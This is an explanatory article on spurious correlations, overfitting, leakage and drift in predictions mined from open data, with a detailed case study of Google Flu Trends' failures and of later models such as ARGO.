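# Spurious signals and overfitting when AI systems mine open data for predictions

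## What is prediction from open data, and in what ways can it mislead?

Prediction from open data means estimating something nobody yet knows from information that anyone, or any registered researcher, can obtain. This includes counts of web searches, news archives, public surveys, official statistics, prices and public health records. People have used it to try to predict epidemics, unrest, crime, wars and turns in the economy. Software does most of the searching. A program might compare the record of past epidemics with thousands or millions of data series and keep the ones that match best. Some of those matches hold up and are useful. Others appear only because the program compared so many series, and the two kinds can look equally good until new data arrive.

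The target is the quantity or event that someone wants to predict, and a predictor is a data series or variable used to predict it. If the target is the number of people who visit a city's clinics each week, the weekly number of searches for "fever" is a possible predictor. A nowcast estimates a present quantity whose official figure has not come out yet, such as "about 4,100 people are visiting the clinics this week". A forecast is a statement, usually a probability, about something that has not yet happened, such as "there is a 30% chance that weekly visits pass 6,000 before the end of January". *Forecasting and nowcasting*, a section of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, uses influenza to explain the demand for nowcasts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collect reports from selected doctors, but cleaning and processing the reports takes time, so the published figures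 describe the flu two weeks ago, while an agency in the middle of an outbreak wants figures for today.

Neither kind of prediction requires the predictor to cause the outcome. Bit by Bit contrasts a person deciding about a rain dance, who must know whether dancing brings rain, with a person deciding about an umbrella, who needs only an accurate forecast. A predictor with no causal role works well as long as it keeps matching the outcome. Most of what goes wrong in this field therefore comes from spurious correlations rather than from mistaking correlation for causation. Spurious correlations here are matches that do not continue in new data, or that reflect only a trend or season the two series share.

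### The standard procedure

The health office of an invented city wants to know how many people are visiting its clinics this week, but the official counts come in two weeks late. The office has 156 weeks of past counts, and this series is its prediction target.

Next it gathers candidates by downloading the weekly volume of a million search terms over the same 156 weeks, on subjects as different as fever and football. Nobody needs to choose the terms. *Google Correlate Whitepaper* (Mohebbi, Vanderkam and colleagues, 2011) presented a public tool that took any series a user supplied and returned the search terms that best matched it. The user needed no prior knowledge of the subject. *Nearest Neighbor Search in Google Correlate* (Vanderkam and Schonberger, 2013) reported searching millions of candidates in under 200 milliseconds. Google has since discontinued the tool, but other tools do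 similar work.

Then comes scoring. The office puts the last 52 weeks aside and, on the other 104, computes each term's correlation coefficient with clinic visits. The coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. It is near 1 when weeks with more searches than usual are also weeks with proportionally more visits, near −1 when more searches go with fewer visits, and near 0 when a straight line relating the two is no help. For weekly searches x and visits y, with averages x̄ and ȳ:

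r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Researchers often attach a p-value to such a score. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, define it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. Here the model would be that searches and visits are unrelated. With 104 independent weeks, an r of about 0.19 has a p-value of 0.05, so one unrelated term in twenty would score at least that far from zero. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the match is a fluke. The calculation also assumes that the office looked at only one term. Among a million unrelated terms, about 50,000 would have p-values below 0.05.

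The office keeps the 20 terms with the highest coefficients, adds up their volumes and fits a formula that turns the total into an estimate of visits. The danger at this step is overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in past data and so does worse on new data than on old. If a singer's tour happened to coincide with the worst weeks for coughs, searches for the singer may well rank among the 20, but they will be useless for estimating visits the next year.

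The office set aside the 52 weeks to catch this. They are a holdout, data used only to test the model and not to build it. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, from a forecasting textbook, explains that how well a model fits the data used to build it does not reliably indicate how large its later errors will be. A holdout gives a fair test only once. If the office tries thirty models and publishes the one that does best on the 52 weeks, it has used those weeks to choose the model, and they no longer test it fairly. *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* includes this practice in Chatfield's list of ways to improve a forecast unfairly.

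The office could instead run a backtest, which tries the model on past events using only the information available at the time. It would fit the model on weeks 1 to 104 and predict week 105, then add week 105 to the data and predict week 106, and so on. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes backtesting as a substitute for the gold standard, which is to collect predictions about events that are still open and score them once the outcomes are known. Researchers use backtests because waiting for those outcomes can take months or years.

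Whichever test it runs, the office needs a baseline, a simple rule that the model must beat to show it adds anything. Suppose the model's estimates miss by 300 visits a week on average, while repeating the latest official count, which is two weeks old, misses by 310. The model improves on the baseline by only 10 visits a week. Choi and Varian, in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, recommend using as a baseline the best model possible without search data, often fitted to the target's own past values, then adding the search data and measuring how much the forecasts of unseen periods improve.

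Finally, the office publishes a report with the 20 terms and the score on the holdout. The report might not mention the other 999,980 terms. Each of those terms was a trial, and so was each model and setting that somebody tried and dropped. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose the number of hypotheses they explored, because selective reporting leaves the published p-values "essentially uninterpretable".

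The example is close to a real one, apart from its size. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) scored 50 million search queries by how well they matched US flu figures, kept 45 and tested them on 42 held-out weeks. The resulting system, Google Flu Trends, did well at first and badly later.

### Five ways a good past score can mislead

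A model can score well on the past and still be useless, or much less useful than it looks, for five distinct reasons:

- a large search has turned up a chance match;
- predictor and target share a trend or a season;
- the data source is unrepresentative, or it changes;
- the outcome has leaked into the inputs;
- the event is so rare that most alarms are false.

They are worth keeping apart because new data expose them in different ways, and in some cases hardly at all.

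Chance matches are the clearest example of how open data can mislead. *Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers fed six kinds of random series, about 500 of each, into Google Correlate. Because the series were random, any match with a real search term was due to chance. One kind was the random walk, in which each week's value is last week's value plus a random step. For 99% of the random walks, the tool found at least one search term with a correlation above 0.6. The best match for each walk averaged 0.87, and the highest reached 0.98. According to the paper, even a correlation of 0.96 would not rule out chance for a target that behaves like a random walk. Other kinds of series produced fewer strong matches. When the random numbers were independent draws from a uniform distribution, one for each US state, 22% of the series had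 a match above 0.6.

A sensible-looking list of search terms doesn't give much protection against spurious matches either. One of the random walks matched a cluster of searches about pregnancy, and all 90 terms the tool listed for it correlated at 0.93 or higher. Anyone who got that list back for a real economic series would quickly have found a way to explain it.

On new weeks of data, a term that matched by chance scores no better than any other unrelated term. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) derives a similar result for trading strategies with no predictive power. As the search includes more strategies that really differ from one another, the selected strategy's past score rises slowly, but its score on later data not used to choose it does not. Such a result is an artefact of scale, produced by the amount searched rather than by any link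 with the event. Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, prove that for any type of correlation there is a size beyond which every database must contain it, even one full of random numbers. Such correlations appear "only due to the size, not the nature, of data". The proof does not establish how large a database must be before this matters in practice, but the experiment with random series suggests that search databases have been large enough for some time.

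Shared trends can produce misleading correlations even without a large search. In a classic example, Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911 and found a correlation of 0.95. By the usual test, the odds against such a figure arising by chance were many millions to one, but Yule thought the correlation "simply sheer nonsense". The test assumes that each year's value is independent of the previous year's, which was true of neither series. Both drifted downwards for most of the period, so the 46 years of data contained far less evidence than 46 independent observations would.

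Yule also worked out the effect of more data, using two slow waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation is zero over a complete cycle but close to 1 or −1 over almost any short stretch. A second short stretch can therefore confirm a spurious correlation as easily as reverse it, and only a much longer record brings the correlation close to zero. The same problem largely explains why the random walks did so badly in Google Correlate, since they drift and drifting series are easy to match.

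A spurious signal is even harder to catch with a holdout when it follows the same seasonal pattern as the outcome. In the invented city, searches for ski boots rise every winter along with clinic visits, including in the 52 held-out weeks, so the term passes the test and keeps predicting well until an illness arrives in June. The remedy is to remove the seasonal pattern first. *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence* (2026), a study of drought in Bangladesh, subtracts each calendar month's average from the weather predictors because the annual cycle would otherwise inflate the relationships. The health office could make a similar correction by using clinic visits in the same week last year as a baseline, since ski-boot searches would add nothing to it.

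When a source is unrepresentative or changing, a link found in it may be real but hold only for certain people, places or years. Data on searches for "fever" exclude an elderly patient who telephones the clinic instead of searching the web. Searches about illness also rise when television reports an outbreak on another continent, or when the search company starts suggesting "flu symptoms" to everyone who types "cough". *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital but did not generalize to another, because the two hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. Proper testing reveals a chance match right away, whereas a link of this kind fails immediately only on new data from elsewhere. On new data from the same place, it may hold for months before the errors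 grow and tend to lean in one direction.

Leakage means that a model's inputs or training contain information that would not be available when a real prediction is made. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a study that predicted high blood pressure using, among other things, whether the patient was taking drugs for it. Most cases are less obvious. If the health office picks its 20 terms using all 156 weeks and only then sets aside the last 52 for testing, data from those 52 weeks has already influenced the choice of predictors. Nikolopoulos mentions trading rules whose backtests include only the companies that survived to the end of the period, although no investor could have known at the start which ones would. An automatic search makes the problem worse because a leaked predictor scores higher than the legitimate ones, so the search keeps it.

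Leakage is common. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 fields that together identified 294 affected papers, a count they consider a lower bound. Their definition is broader than the one above because it includes unrepresentative test data, but the two faults behave differently. A leaky model fails as soon as it is put to real use, because the extra information is no longer available. Until then, it can pass repeated backtests if they all have the same leak.

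Predictions of rare events can mislead even when the model is sound. Suppose the health office stops estimating visits and wants an alarm for weeks in which they double, which happened once in its three years of records. A program that never raises the alarm is right in 155 weeks out of 156, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan count the use of plain accuracy for lopsided data among the errors in their survey. An alarm that does catch most surges can still be wrong nearly every time it sounds, because there are so many ordinary weeks that even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than true ones. This can happen even if the model catches the same share of surges and misfires on the same share of ordinary weeks as it did in testing. The office will be most surprised if the original test used equal numbers of surge weeks and ordinary weeks. It would also need a long time to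 check that the alarm catches most surges, since at one surge every three years it would wait thirty years to see ten.

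## What went wrong with Google Flu Trends?

Google Flu Trends, which estimated current flu levels in the United States from web searches, failed twice. It missed the first wave of a pandemic in the spring of 2009, and in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates rose to more than double the official figure. The first failure was mainly overfitting, because Google had built the system on four ordinary winters and the pandemic began in spring. The second began as drift, when people's searches changed in ways that had little to do with flu levels. The error grew so large because Google did not recalibrate the system, although its estimates kept exceeding the official figures.

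### How Google built it

Google Flu Trends estimated the percentage of visits to a network of reporting doctors that were for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC published this figure for nine regions, after a delay of one to two weeks. For predictors, Ginsberg and colleagues took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States, on every subject, and divided each query's weekly count by the total number of searches in the same place that week. Otherwise, many queries would have seemed to grow more popular simply because more people were using Google.

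The team then tested each query on its own, in each region, with the formula

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q) + ε

Here P is the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, Q is the query's share of all searches, β₀ and β₁ are numbers chosen to fit the data, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Every real number is the logit of some share between 0 and 1, so the formula can never give an impossible share such as −2%.

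Each region had 128 weeks of flu-season data, ending in March 2007. The team fitted the formula to 96 weeks and checked it on the other 32, rotating the weeks until each had been used in a check. In total, they fitted 450 million models, one for each of 50 million queries in each of nine regions. They averaged each query's results across the regions to get its score, so a query that matched flu by luck in one region ranked below one that matched it in all nine.

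To decide how many queries to keep, the team added them together in rank order and checked how well the total matched flu data from weeks left out of the fitting. The match was best with 45 queries and dropped steeply after the 81st, "oscar nominations", was added. All of the top 45 concerned flu, its symptoms, remedies and complications, or related illnesses. Of the next 55, 19 were unrelated to flu, including "high school basketball", and those 19 accounted for more than half of that group's search volume.

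Critics later said the developers threw out peculiar search terms ad hoc. According to the paper, an automatic cut-off excluded them. That is more defensible but leaves the same worry, because the scoring could not distinguish queries about flu from queries about other things that happen in winter. Keeping the top 45 queries removed only the winter queries that ranked lower. Searches for cold remedies and bronchitis, which also rise in winter for reasons other than flu, stayed in.

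The model used the 45 queries' combined share of all searches as its only predictor and applied the same formula to every region. Its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the official figures over the fitting period and 0.97 over 42 later weeks, which the team had not used in any earlier step. This was a proper holdout, but it covered little more than one winter, so it could not show whether the model was tracking flu or just the season.

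Ginsberg and colleagues wrote that they had not designed Google Flu Trends to replace traditional surveillance. They warned that a recall of a popular cold remedy, or panic among healthy people during a pandemic, could cause false alerts.

### The missed wave of 2009

In April 2009 a new strain of influenza, H1N1, was spreading in the United States, and doctors in some areas saw a surge of patients well outside the usual season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) estimated the visits above the normal seasonal level and compared them with the excess in Google's estimates. Nationally, Flu Trends showed 3% of the excess. In New York City, influenza-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits in the worst week, while the Flu Trends estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

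*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, attributes the error largely to the mix of queries. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48% of the original model's search volume. These searches had followed the official figures closely in earlier years but fell well short of them during the pandemic, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept pace. People may search differently when they fall ill in warm weather. Some people with mild symptoms also went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks, which would have raised the official figures.

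The training data also included no summer weeks. The CDC had supplied no figures for weeks outside the flu season, so Ginsberg and colleagues left those weeks out.

This was a fairly subtle kind of overfitting. Most of the 45 queries plainly concerned illness, but the model had fitted the way Americans search during a winter epidemic, when colds, bronchitis and flu all rise together. Olson and colleagues report that R², the square of the correlation, fell nationally from 0.91 in the years used for fitting to 0.64 afterwards, and from 0.89 to 0.03 for New York. Cook and colleagues point out that the model had done about as well on held-out data as on the data used to fit it, which suggested that Google was not overfitting. That test rules out chance matches, but not a pattern that the held-out winter shared with the others.

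Google launched a rebuilt model in September 2009, after adding the pandemic's first months to the training data. The new version used about 160 queries instead of about 40, and only 11 appeared in both. Searches about flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69% of the query volume. For the first wave, the new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with official figures, compared with 0.29 for the old model, but this is weak evidence because Google had fitted the new model to that wave. The autumn wave was a fairer test because the new model was running live by then. Olson and colleagues found that it followed the national rise and fall almost perfectly (R² of 0.98), although it captured only 74% of the excess visits.

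### Two years of high estimates

Flu Trends was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. Few people noticed at first because flu was mild in 2011–12, so even proportionally large errors were small in percentage points. *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own review by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, puts the largest national error before the 2012–13 season at 1.13 percentage points, in the first week of 2012. The estimate that week was 2.86% and the official figure was 1.74%, an overestimate of nearly two-thirds. In the week of 13 January 2013, the estimate was 10.56% and the official figure was 4.52%.

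Google had used correlation to select queries and judge the model, but correlation stayed high even when the model greatly overestimated flu. In 2012–13 the national R² was 0.90, yet Olson and colleagues found that Flu Trends estimated the epidemic at 2.68 times its actual size. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, regardless of their levels. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5, which correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15. Flu Trends also mistimed the start and peak of the season, which Copeland and colleagues describe as what Google cared about most. By Olson and colleagues' measure, it put the national onset eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late.

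Copeland and colleagues attribute the error to heavy news coverage of the flu season, which they argue led worried people to search for flu whether or not they were ill. Google already had a filter for this, but it was designed to detect sudden spikes, because search spikes caused by news usually last three to seven days. In 2012–13 the extra searching lasted the whole season, and the filter didn't remove it.

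A widely cited 2014 critique found this explanation incomplete because one season's news could not account for errors that had begun in 2011. It added that earlier media panics over bird flu and swine flu had not caused similar problems for the 2009 model. The first objection is strong, but the second is weaker than it looks because Google had fitted the 2009 model to data from both episodes.

The critics suspected changes to Google's search page. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone who searches for "flu" and then clicks on a suggested search for flu treatments adds a second flu-related search without any increase in flu. The critics found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell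 with Flu Trends' errors. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up by the same group, repeats that such changes were probably at least partly responsible. The dates fit, but the evidence is itself a set of correlations from search data, and news coverage may well have contributed. In either case, the relationship between searches and illness had changed, which is an example of drift.

The critique also popularized the phrase "big data hubris", the often unspoken assumption that very large data sets can replace traditional data collection rather than add to it. The phrase is an unfair description of the developers' stated aims. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) object that people judged the system against goals it was never meant to meet. The phrase is a fairer description of how the system ran, because the weekly estimate used only search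 data and not the official figures for recent weeks, which were free and mostly accurate.

These problems were harder to sort out because Google never published the 45 queries, and critics could not reproduce the system with Google's public tools. Copeland and colleagues give a reason for keeping the list private. When the *New York Times* printed one of the queries in 2008, searches for it immediately rose. Publishing the whole list could have spoiled the measurements, but keeping it private meant that nobody outside Google could see which queries were drifting.

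### How much would recalibration have helped?

In a 2011 paper, Cook and colleagues wrote that Google updated its flu models every year and would continue to. Copeland and colleagues report that Google did not, because the 2009 model "performed quite well on subsequent years". The US model therefore ran unchanged for nearly four years, until August 2013.

Google later reran the worst weeks of the 2012–13 season with other versions of the model, which helps separate the causes. One was the same model retrained on data up to 2012. Another used an elastic net, which gives each query its own weight and shrinks the weights of queries that add little. All figures are percentages of doctor visits.

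| Week beginning | Official figure | Flu Trends as published | Same model, retrained | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07 | 7.90 | 6.17 | 5.26 |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 6.38 | 5.15 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 7.62 | 6.20 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | 8.21 | 5.82 |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 | 7.44 | 5.39 |

Over these five weeks the published estimates were too high by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Retraining the model cut that to 2.4, so a little under half of the excess came from using an old model. The elastic net cut it to 0.8. The published model added all the queries into one total, so a surge in a few popular ones raised the whole estimate. The elastic net weighted queries separately, which limited this effect. Google tried these alternatives after it knew how the season had turned out, so the elastic net's result is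 probably somewhat better than it would have been in live use.

Even the retrained model did not learn from the season in progress. One week's error in Flu Trends helped to predict the next week's, as noted in the 2014 critique, so anyone comparing the estimates with the official reports could have corrected for much of the excess as it happened. Kandula and Shaman tested such a correction using a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. Each week they gave it the current Flu Trends estimate and the previous three weeks of estimates and official figures, using only information available at the time.

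Outside 2012–13, the correction cut the mean squared error of Flu Trends by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215. In 2012–13, it cut the error by 89%, from 5.753 to 0.617 (the paper's abstract says 80%). That season looks so extreme because squaring the errors gives extra weight to the largest ones. The correction used no new search data and no knowledge of Google's queries, so most of the 2012–13 error could have been avoided with data already available. Drift caused the errors, which persisted for so long because nobody recalibrated the system.

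### Was it better than repeating last week's figure?

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Flu Trends with a baseline they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's percentage of flu-related visits will equal last week's official figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic had an average error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends.

That comparison slightly favours the rule, because it uses final official figures. The CDC revises its reports as late returns come in, and somebody applying the rule at the time would have had only the first version. Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the test with first reports, for the weeks that had them. The rule was still more accurate, with an error of 0.27 against 0.42 for Google Flu Trends, but the margin was smaller.

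Kandula and Shaman also point out that most earlier studies ignored the errors in the official figures available at the time. They measured both Flu Trends and the first official reports against the final figures. Leaving out 2012–13, the mean squared error was 0.364 for Flu Trends and 0.143 for the first reports, a ratio of about 2.5. The two errors were almost equal in the region where Flu Trends compared best. They conclude that Flu Trends was less bad than its reputation and that, with their correction, it beat the first official reports. Their numbers clearly support only the first conclusion. With the correction, Flu Trends had an error of 0.215, which is lower than the 0.301 they give for the official data in their one-week-ahead comparison but higher than the 0.143 above. However, the corrected estimate would have been available about a week before the official report.

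Flu Trends was much less accurate on its own than a model using past official figures and the time of year, but adding it to that model improved the predictions. The 2014 critique reported mean absolute errors of 0.486 for Flu Trends, 0.311 for the official-data model and 0.232 for a model combining the two, so adding Flu Trends cut the official-data model's error by a quarter. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, did a similar test with models refitted every week and found that adding Flu Trends cut the average error by between 16.0% and 52.7%. The largest gain came when the models could look back only four weeks, which put the version without searches at a serious disadvantage, so the lower end of the range is the better guide.

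Katsikopoulos and colleagues conclude more broadly that simple rules tend to beat complex models when the world changes quickly. Castle (2021) accepts the result in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* but thinks it has more to do with adaptability than with simplicity. Suppose the average level of flu suddenly shifts from μ to μ*. A model built around the old average will be off by about μ* − μ every week until someone updates it. The recency heuristic is off by that amount once, then starts from the new level the next week. However, it also carries last week's random noise into every prediction, and it always lags when an epidemic is growing fast.

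Castle also denies that large searches must overfit. With 10,000 candidate predictors and a significance threshold of 0.0001, only one irrelevant predictor should survive on average. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Katsikopoulos and colleagues answer that cutting 50 million queries to 45 did not prevent Flu Trends from failing. This is true, but it is a poor argument against Castle, whose point is that a model can select its predictors well and still fail when conditions shift. Strict selection would not have corrected for the extra searches people made in 2012.

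The reply also tests a rule that adds part of the latest change to last week's figure. Adding 44% of the change, a share estimated from data before the test period, reduced the average error from 0.20 to 0.17. The recency heuristic also did better than Flu Trends in most weeks in each of the ten US surveillance regions. But all these comparisons concern one disease in one country, and the forecasts were single figures with no range of uncertainty, as Ben Taieb and Taylor point out in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*. The comparisons show that Flu Trends was a poor nowcast, but they are weak evidence about simple and complex models in general.

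### ARGO, a model that refits itself every week

The best evidence for Castle's view is a model with far more moving parts than Flu Trends. ARGO, short for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data", comes from Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. Its formula is

yₜ = μ + Σ αⱼ yₜ₋ⱼ + Σ βᵢ Xᵢₜ + εₜ

The left side is the logit of the official flu percentage in week t. The first sum covers the official figures for the previous 52 weeks, each with its own weight α, and the second covers the logarithms of the current volumes of 100 search terms, each with its own weight β. ARGO re-estimates all the weights every week from the most recent 104 weeks, so a term whose meaning has changed can lose influence as new data come in.

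ARGO has 152 weights but only 104 weeks of data to fit them to, which creates a risk of overfitting. Ordinary fitting would fail because many different sets of weights would match the data perfectly. ARGO therefore minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the combined size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. On average, it kept 14 of the 100 search terms. Its initial list before the pandemic included "basketball standings" and "march vacation", but ARGO usually gave such terms zero weight.

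Yang and colleagues compared ARGO with several alternatives in a backtest covering March 2009 to July 2015. One was an earlier method by Santillana (2014), which also reselected its search queries and updated itself each week but did not use flu's seasonal history. The table shows each method's average error divided by the average error from repeating last week's figure, so a value above 1 means the method did worse than simply repeating that figure.

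| Method | Whole period | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends | 1.83 | 5.03 |
| Santillana: search terms, refitted weekly | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Last three official figures, refitted weekly | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last three official figures plus Flu Trends, refitted weekly | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Weekly refitting alone cut the 2012–13 error from five times that of the simple rule to about the same level. A model also needed data on past flu levels and a separate weight for each search term to do clearly better than the rule. Adding the finished Flu Trends estimate to recent official figures helped very little here, and it made the predictions for 2012–13 slightly worse.

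The surge of searches in 2012–13 also affected ARGO, which misplaced the peak by one week, compared with about four weeks for Flu Trends. It underestimated the first week of the 2009 outbreak but corrected itself the next week. These results come from a backtest, and Yang and colleagues had designed ARGO to avoid the known faults of Flu Trends. When they repeated the test using only the unrevised official figures available each week, ARGO still performed better.

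Google stopped publishing flu estimates in August 2015 and gave selected research teams access to search data instead. Kandula and Shaman report that its last model, introduced in 2014, was not markedly better than the earlier ones. They also report that their own search-based nowcasts had no large errors in 2017–18 and 2018–19, two seasons with unusually large and long outbreaks, but they give no figures for this.

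The COVID-19 pandemic then disrupted flu seasons. Ben Taieb and Taylor, writing during its first year, noted that distancing and lockdowns had reduced reported flu cases in England and said it was unclear how this would affect the comparison between complex models and simple rules. *Bring back Google Flu Trends*, a blog post written after the pandemic, argues that the system was better than its reputation and that public health is worse off without it. The argument has some merit for ordinary seasons. But a search for "fever" may now come from someone with COVID-19, so anyone reviving the system would have to refit it on recent data.

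## Why does searching more data turn up more false patterns?

"More data" can mean more records, more candidate predictors or more model parameters. More records usually weaken chance matches, but more candidate predictors strengthen the best chance match because the search has more opportunities to find one. More parameters can help or harm, depending on the fitting method.

In the invented city, the records are the 104 weeks that the health office uses for fitting, and the candidates are the million search terms. *Foundational principles for large scale inference* (Hero and Rajaratnam, 2015) describes such data as a table with n rows, one for each record, and p columns, one for each variable. Its examples include genetic studies with tens of thousands of genes and fewer than a hundred people, and a study of spam with hundreds of thousands of internet addresses and about 30 points in time.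 Open data usually gain variables faster than records. The health office can download another million search terms in an afternoon, but it needs a year to collect another 52 weekly records.

### How strong is the best chance match?

Suppose that none of the p candidates has anything to do with the target, and that the n records are independent of one another. Hero and Rajaratnam (2011), in *Large Scale Correlation Screening*, give a formula for the probability that one such candidate reaches a correlation of r or more, in either direction. It shrinks roughly in proportion to

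(1 − r²)^((n − 2)/2)

With p candidates, the expected number that reach r is p times this probability. The best match will usually lie near the value of r at which the expected number is 1. Leaving out the constant of proportionality, that value is

r² ≈ 1 − p^(−2/(n − 2))

Google Flu Trends searched 50 million queries using 128 weeks of data. For a search of that size, the formula gives an r of about 0.5, so the best of 50 million series of pure noise would typically look like a moderately good predictor. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes.

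| Unrelated candidates | 13 records | 128 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 1 million | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 50 million | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The short formula runs slightly high. A more exact calculation lowers the 0.50 to 0.47 and the 0.98 to 0.97.

The number of records affects false matches far more than the number of candidates does. The best of 50 million candidates over 1,000 records (0.19) is a weaker match than the best of 100 candidates over 128 records (0.27). In an example from Hero and Rajaratnam's 2015 paper, a researcher who goes from 100 records to 200 can go from 10,000 variables to 10 billion without raising the rate of false positives.

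Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, study a geometric version of this problem. After its average is subtracted, each series can be treated as an arrow in a space with about as many dimensions as there are records. The correlation between two series is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so unrelated series should be roughly at right angles, as nearly all random arrows are when there are many dimensions. But each new candidate series adds an arrow, and with enough arrows, one will point close to the target's direction by accident. More records make such accidents less likely, because each record adds a dimension and leaves more room between the arrows.

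The strongest chance correlation grows slowly with the size of the search. *Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression* (Fan, Guo and Hao, 2010) shows that, for p candidates and n observations, it is close to √(2 ln p / n) as long as p is not too large for n, so it depends on p only through its logarithm. The number of chance correlations above a fixed threshold can change much faster. Among 50 million unrelated queries over 128 independent weeks, about 29,000 would have a correlation stronger than 0.3, about 150 stronger than 0.4, and most likely none stronger than 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 to get a few more predictors may therefore add about 150 false ones.

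Searching all pairs of series for correlations produces stronger false matches than searching for series that match a single target. *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (Cai and Jiang, 2011) works out the strongest correlation among all pairs of unrelated series. For 50 million series with 128 records each, that correlation is about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for a single target.

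Chance matches can also displace real predictors. Fan, Guo and Hao give the example of a target equal to 2·X₁ + 0.3·X₂ plus noise. If an unrelated variable, X₉, happens to have a correlation of 0.5 with the noise, a search may well choose it ahead of X₂. The model then includes a false predictor and omits a real one. The model's estimated error is also too low, because X₉ fits part of the noise.

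The problem grows when a model combines several of its best matches. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, define the maximum spurious correlation as the highest correlation that any combination of a given number of predictors, chosen from a larger set, can achieve with a target unrelated to all of them. In their example, which uses data on gene activity in 90 people, a standard method picked 25 out of 47,292 measurements, and the 25 together fitted the activity of one further gene with a correlation of 0.92. Fan and colleagues argue that this figure should be compared with the best that 25 unrelated measurements could do after the same search, rather than with zero. The short formula gives 0.47 for the best single unrelated measurement, and a weighted combination of 25 could go much higher. Flu Trends added up its 45 queries without weighting them individually, which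 left it less room to fit noise in this way.

### Slow-moving series contain fewer records than they seem to

The calculation so far has assumed that weeks are independent, but if this week's flu figure is high, next week's probably will be too. The lag-one autocorrelation, ρ, measures this dependence as the correlation between each value in a series and the value before it.

Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace the standard correction to a 1935 paper by the statistician M. S. Bartlett. For two unrelated series with lag-one autocorrelations ρ₁ and ρ₂, the effective number of records is

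n_eff = n(1 − ρ₁ρ₂)/(1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

If both series have an autocorrelation of 0.9, 128 weeks of data carry only as much information as 128 × 0.19/1.81, or about 13, independent weeks. The strongest correlation expected by chance among 50 million candidates then rises from about 0.5 to about 0.97. If either autocorrelation is zero, the effective number of weeks stays at 128, so it falls only when both series move slowly.

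Ignoring the correction can produce many false findings even without a large search. Afyouni and colleagues compared a brain signal from one person with signals from 114 brain regions of a different person, recorded separately. About 5% of the regions should have passed a 5% test by chance. About 35% passed with the usual calculation, and 2.6% passed with the team's own, more general correction.

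The figure of 0.97 is a rough illustration. It assumes an autocorrelation of 0.9 for every series, and Bartlett's formula assumes that each value depends on the past only through the value just before it. The calculation also treats the 50 million queries as independent, although many are near-duplicates, such as "flu symptoms" and "symptoms of flu". The Google Correlate experiment with random series suggests that this overlap makes chance matches less common. Only 22% of the series with one independent value per state had a match above 0.6, whereas a search through a million independent candidates would have found a match that strong for most of them.

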